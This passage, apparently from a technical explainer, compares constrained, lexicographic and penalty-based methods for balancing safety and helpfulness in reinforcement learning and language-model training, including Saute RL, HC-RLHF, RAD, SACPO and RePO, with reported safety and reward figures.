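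Scoring violations as 0 or 1 also prevents a very safe answer from compensating for a harmful one. A model can still concentrate its permitted violations on one kind of question. A limit of 1% allows a model to fail every time on a topic that makes up 1% of the prompts.

Rare violations can also be severe. On one robot task in *Saute RL*, a method designed to limit the worst outcomes had an average safety cost of only 1.0. At least 90% of the measured costs were zero, but the 99th percentile was 39. The paper's own method, which aims for safety in almost every run, had an average of 0.2 and a 99th percentile of zero, but earned slightly less task reward than the standard Lagrangian method. For language models, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF that address this problem. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence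 that the model meets the limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Putting one objective first

A lexicographic order, in which later objectives only break ties, is stricter than a constraint. With correctness first, the careful style would be chosen even if the brief style were correct 79.9% of the time. Measured scores hardly ever tie exactly, so the second objective would rarely affect the choice.

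Allowing some slack makes the order usable. The designer first finds the highest achievable correctness, 0.8, then maximises brevity while keeping correctness within 0.1 of that value. This gives the same even mixture of careful and brief answers as before, because the second stage is a constrained problem with a lower limit of 0.7 on correctness.

The second stage needs that limit because training on objectives in sequence doesn't by itself give either of them priority. SACPO, another method Peng and colleagues tested, trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other and balances them with a fixed setting. On Llama it produced the largest gain in helpfulness, 2.90 points, but only 53.7% of the model's responses were safe, up from 41.6% before training.

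RePO comes closer to a lexicographic order. It splits each batch of responses into safe and unsafe ones. Safe responses train the model only to be more helpful, while unsafe ones also carry a penalty whose weight never falls. The weight grows as long as any response is unsafe, which gives safety increasing priority. Peng and colleagues use this rule instead of an ordinary multiplier because strong duality may fail when every response must be safe. The usual guarantee of strong duality requires a policy that meets the constraint with room to spare, and there may not be one. They also cap the weight to keep training under control. If some responses are still unsafe when the weight reaches its cap, the model is again maximising a sum with a fixed weight, and enough helpfulness can outweigh the penalty for a harmful answer.
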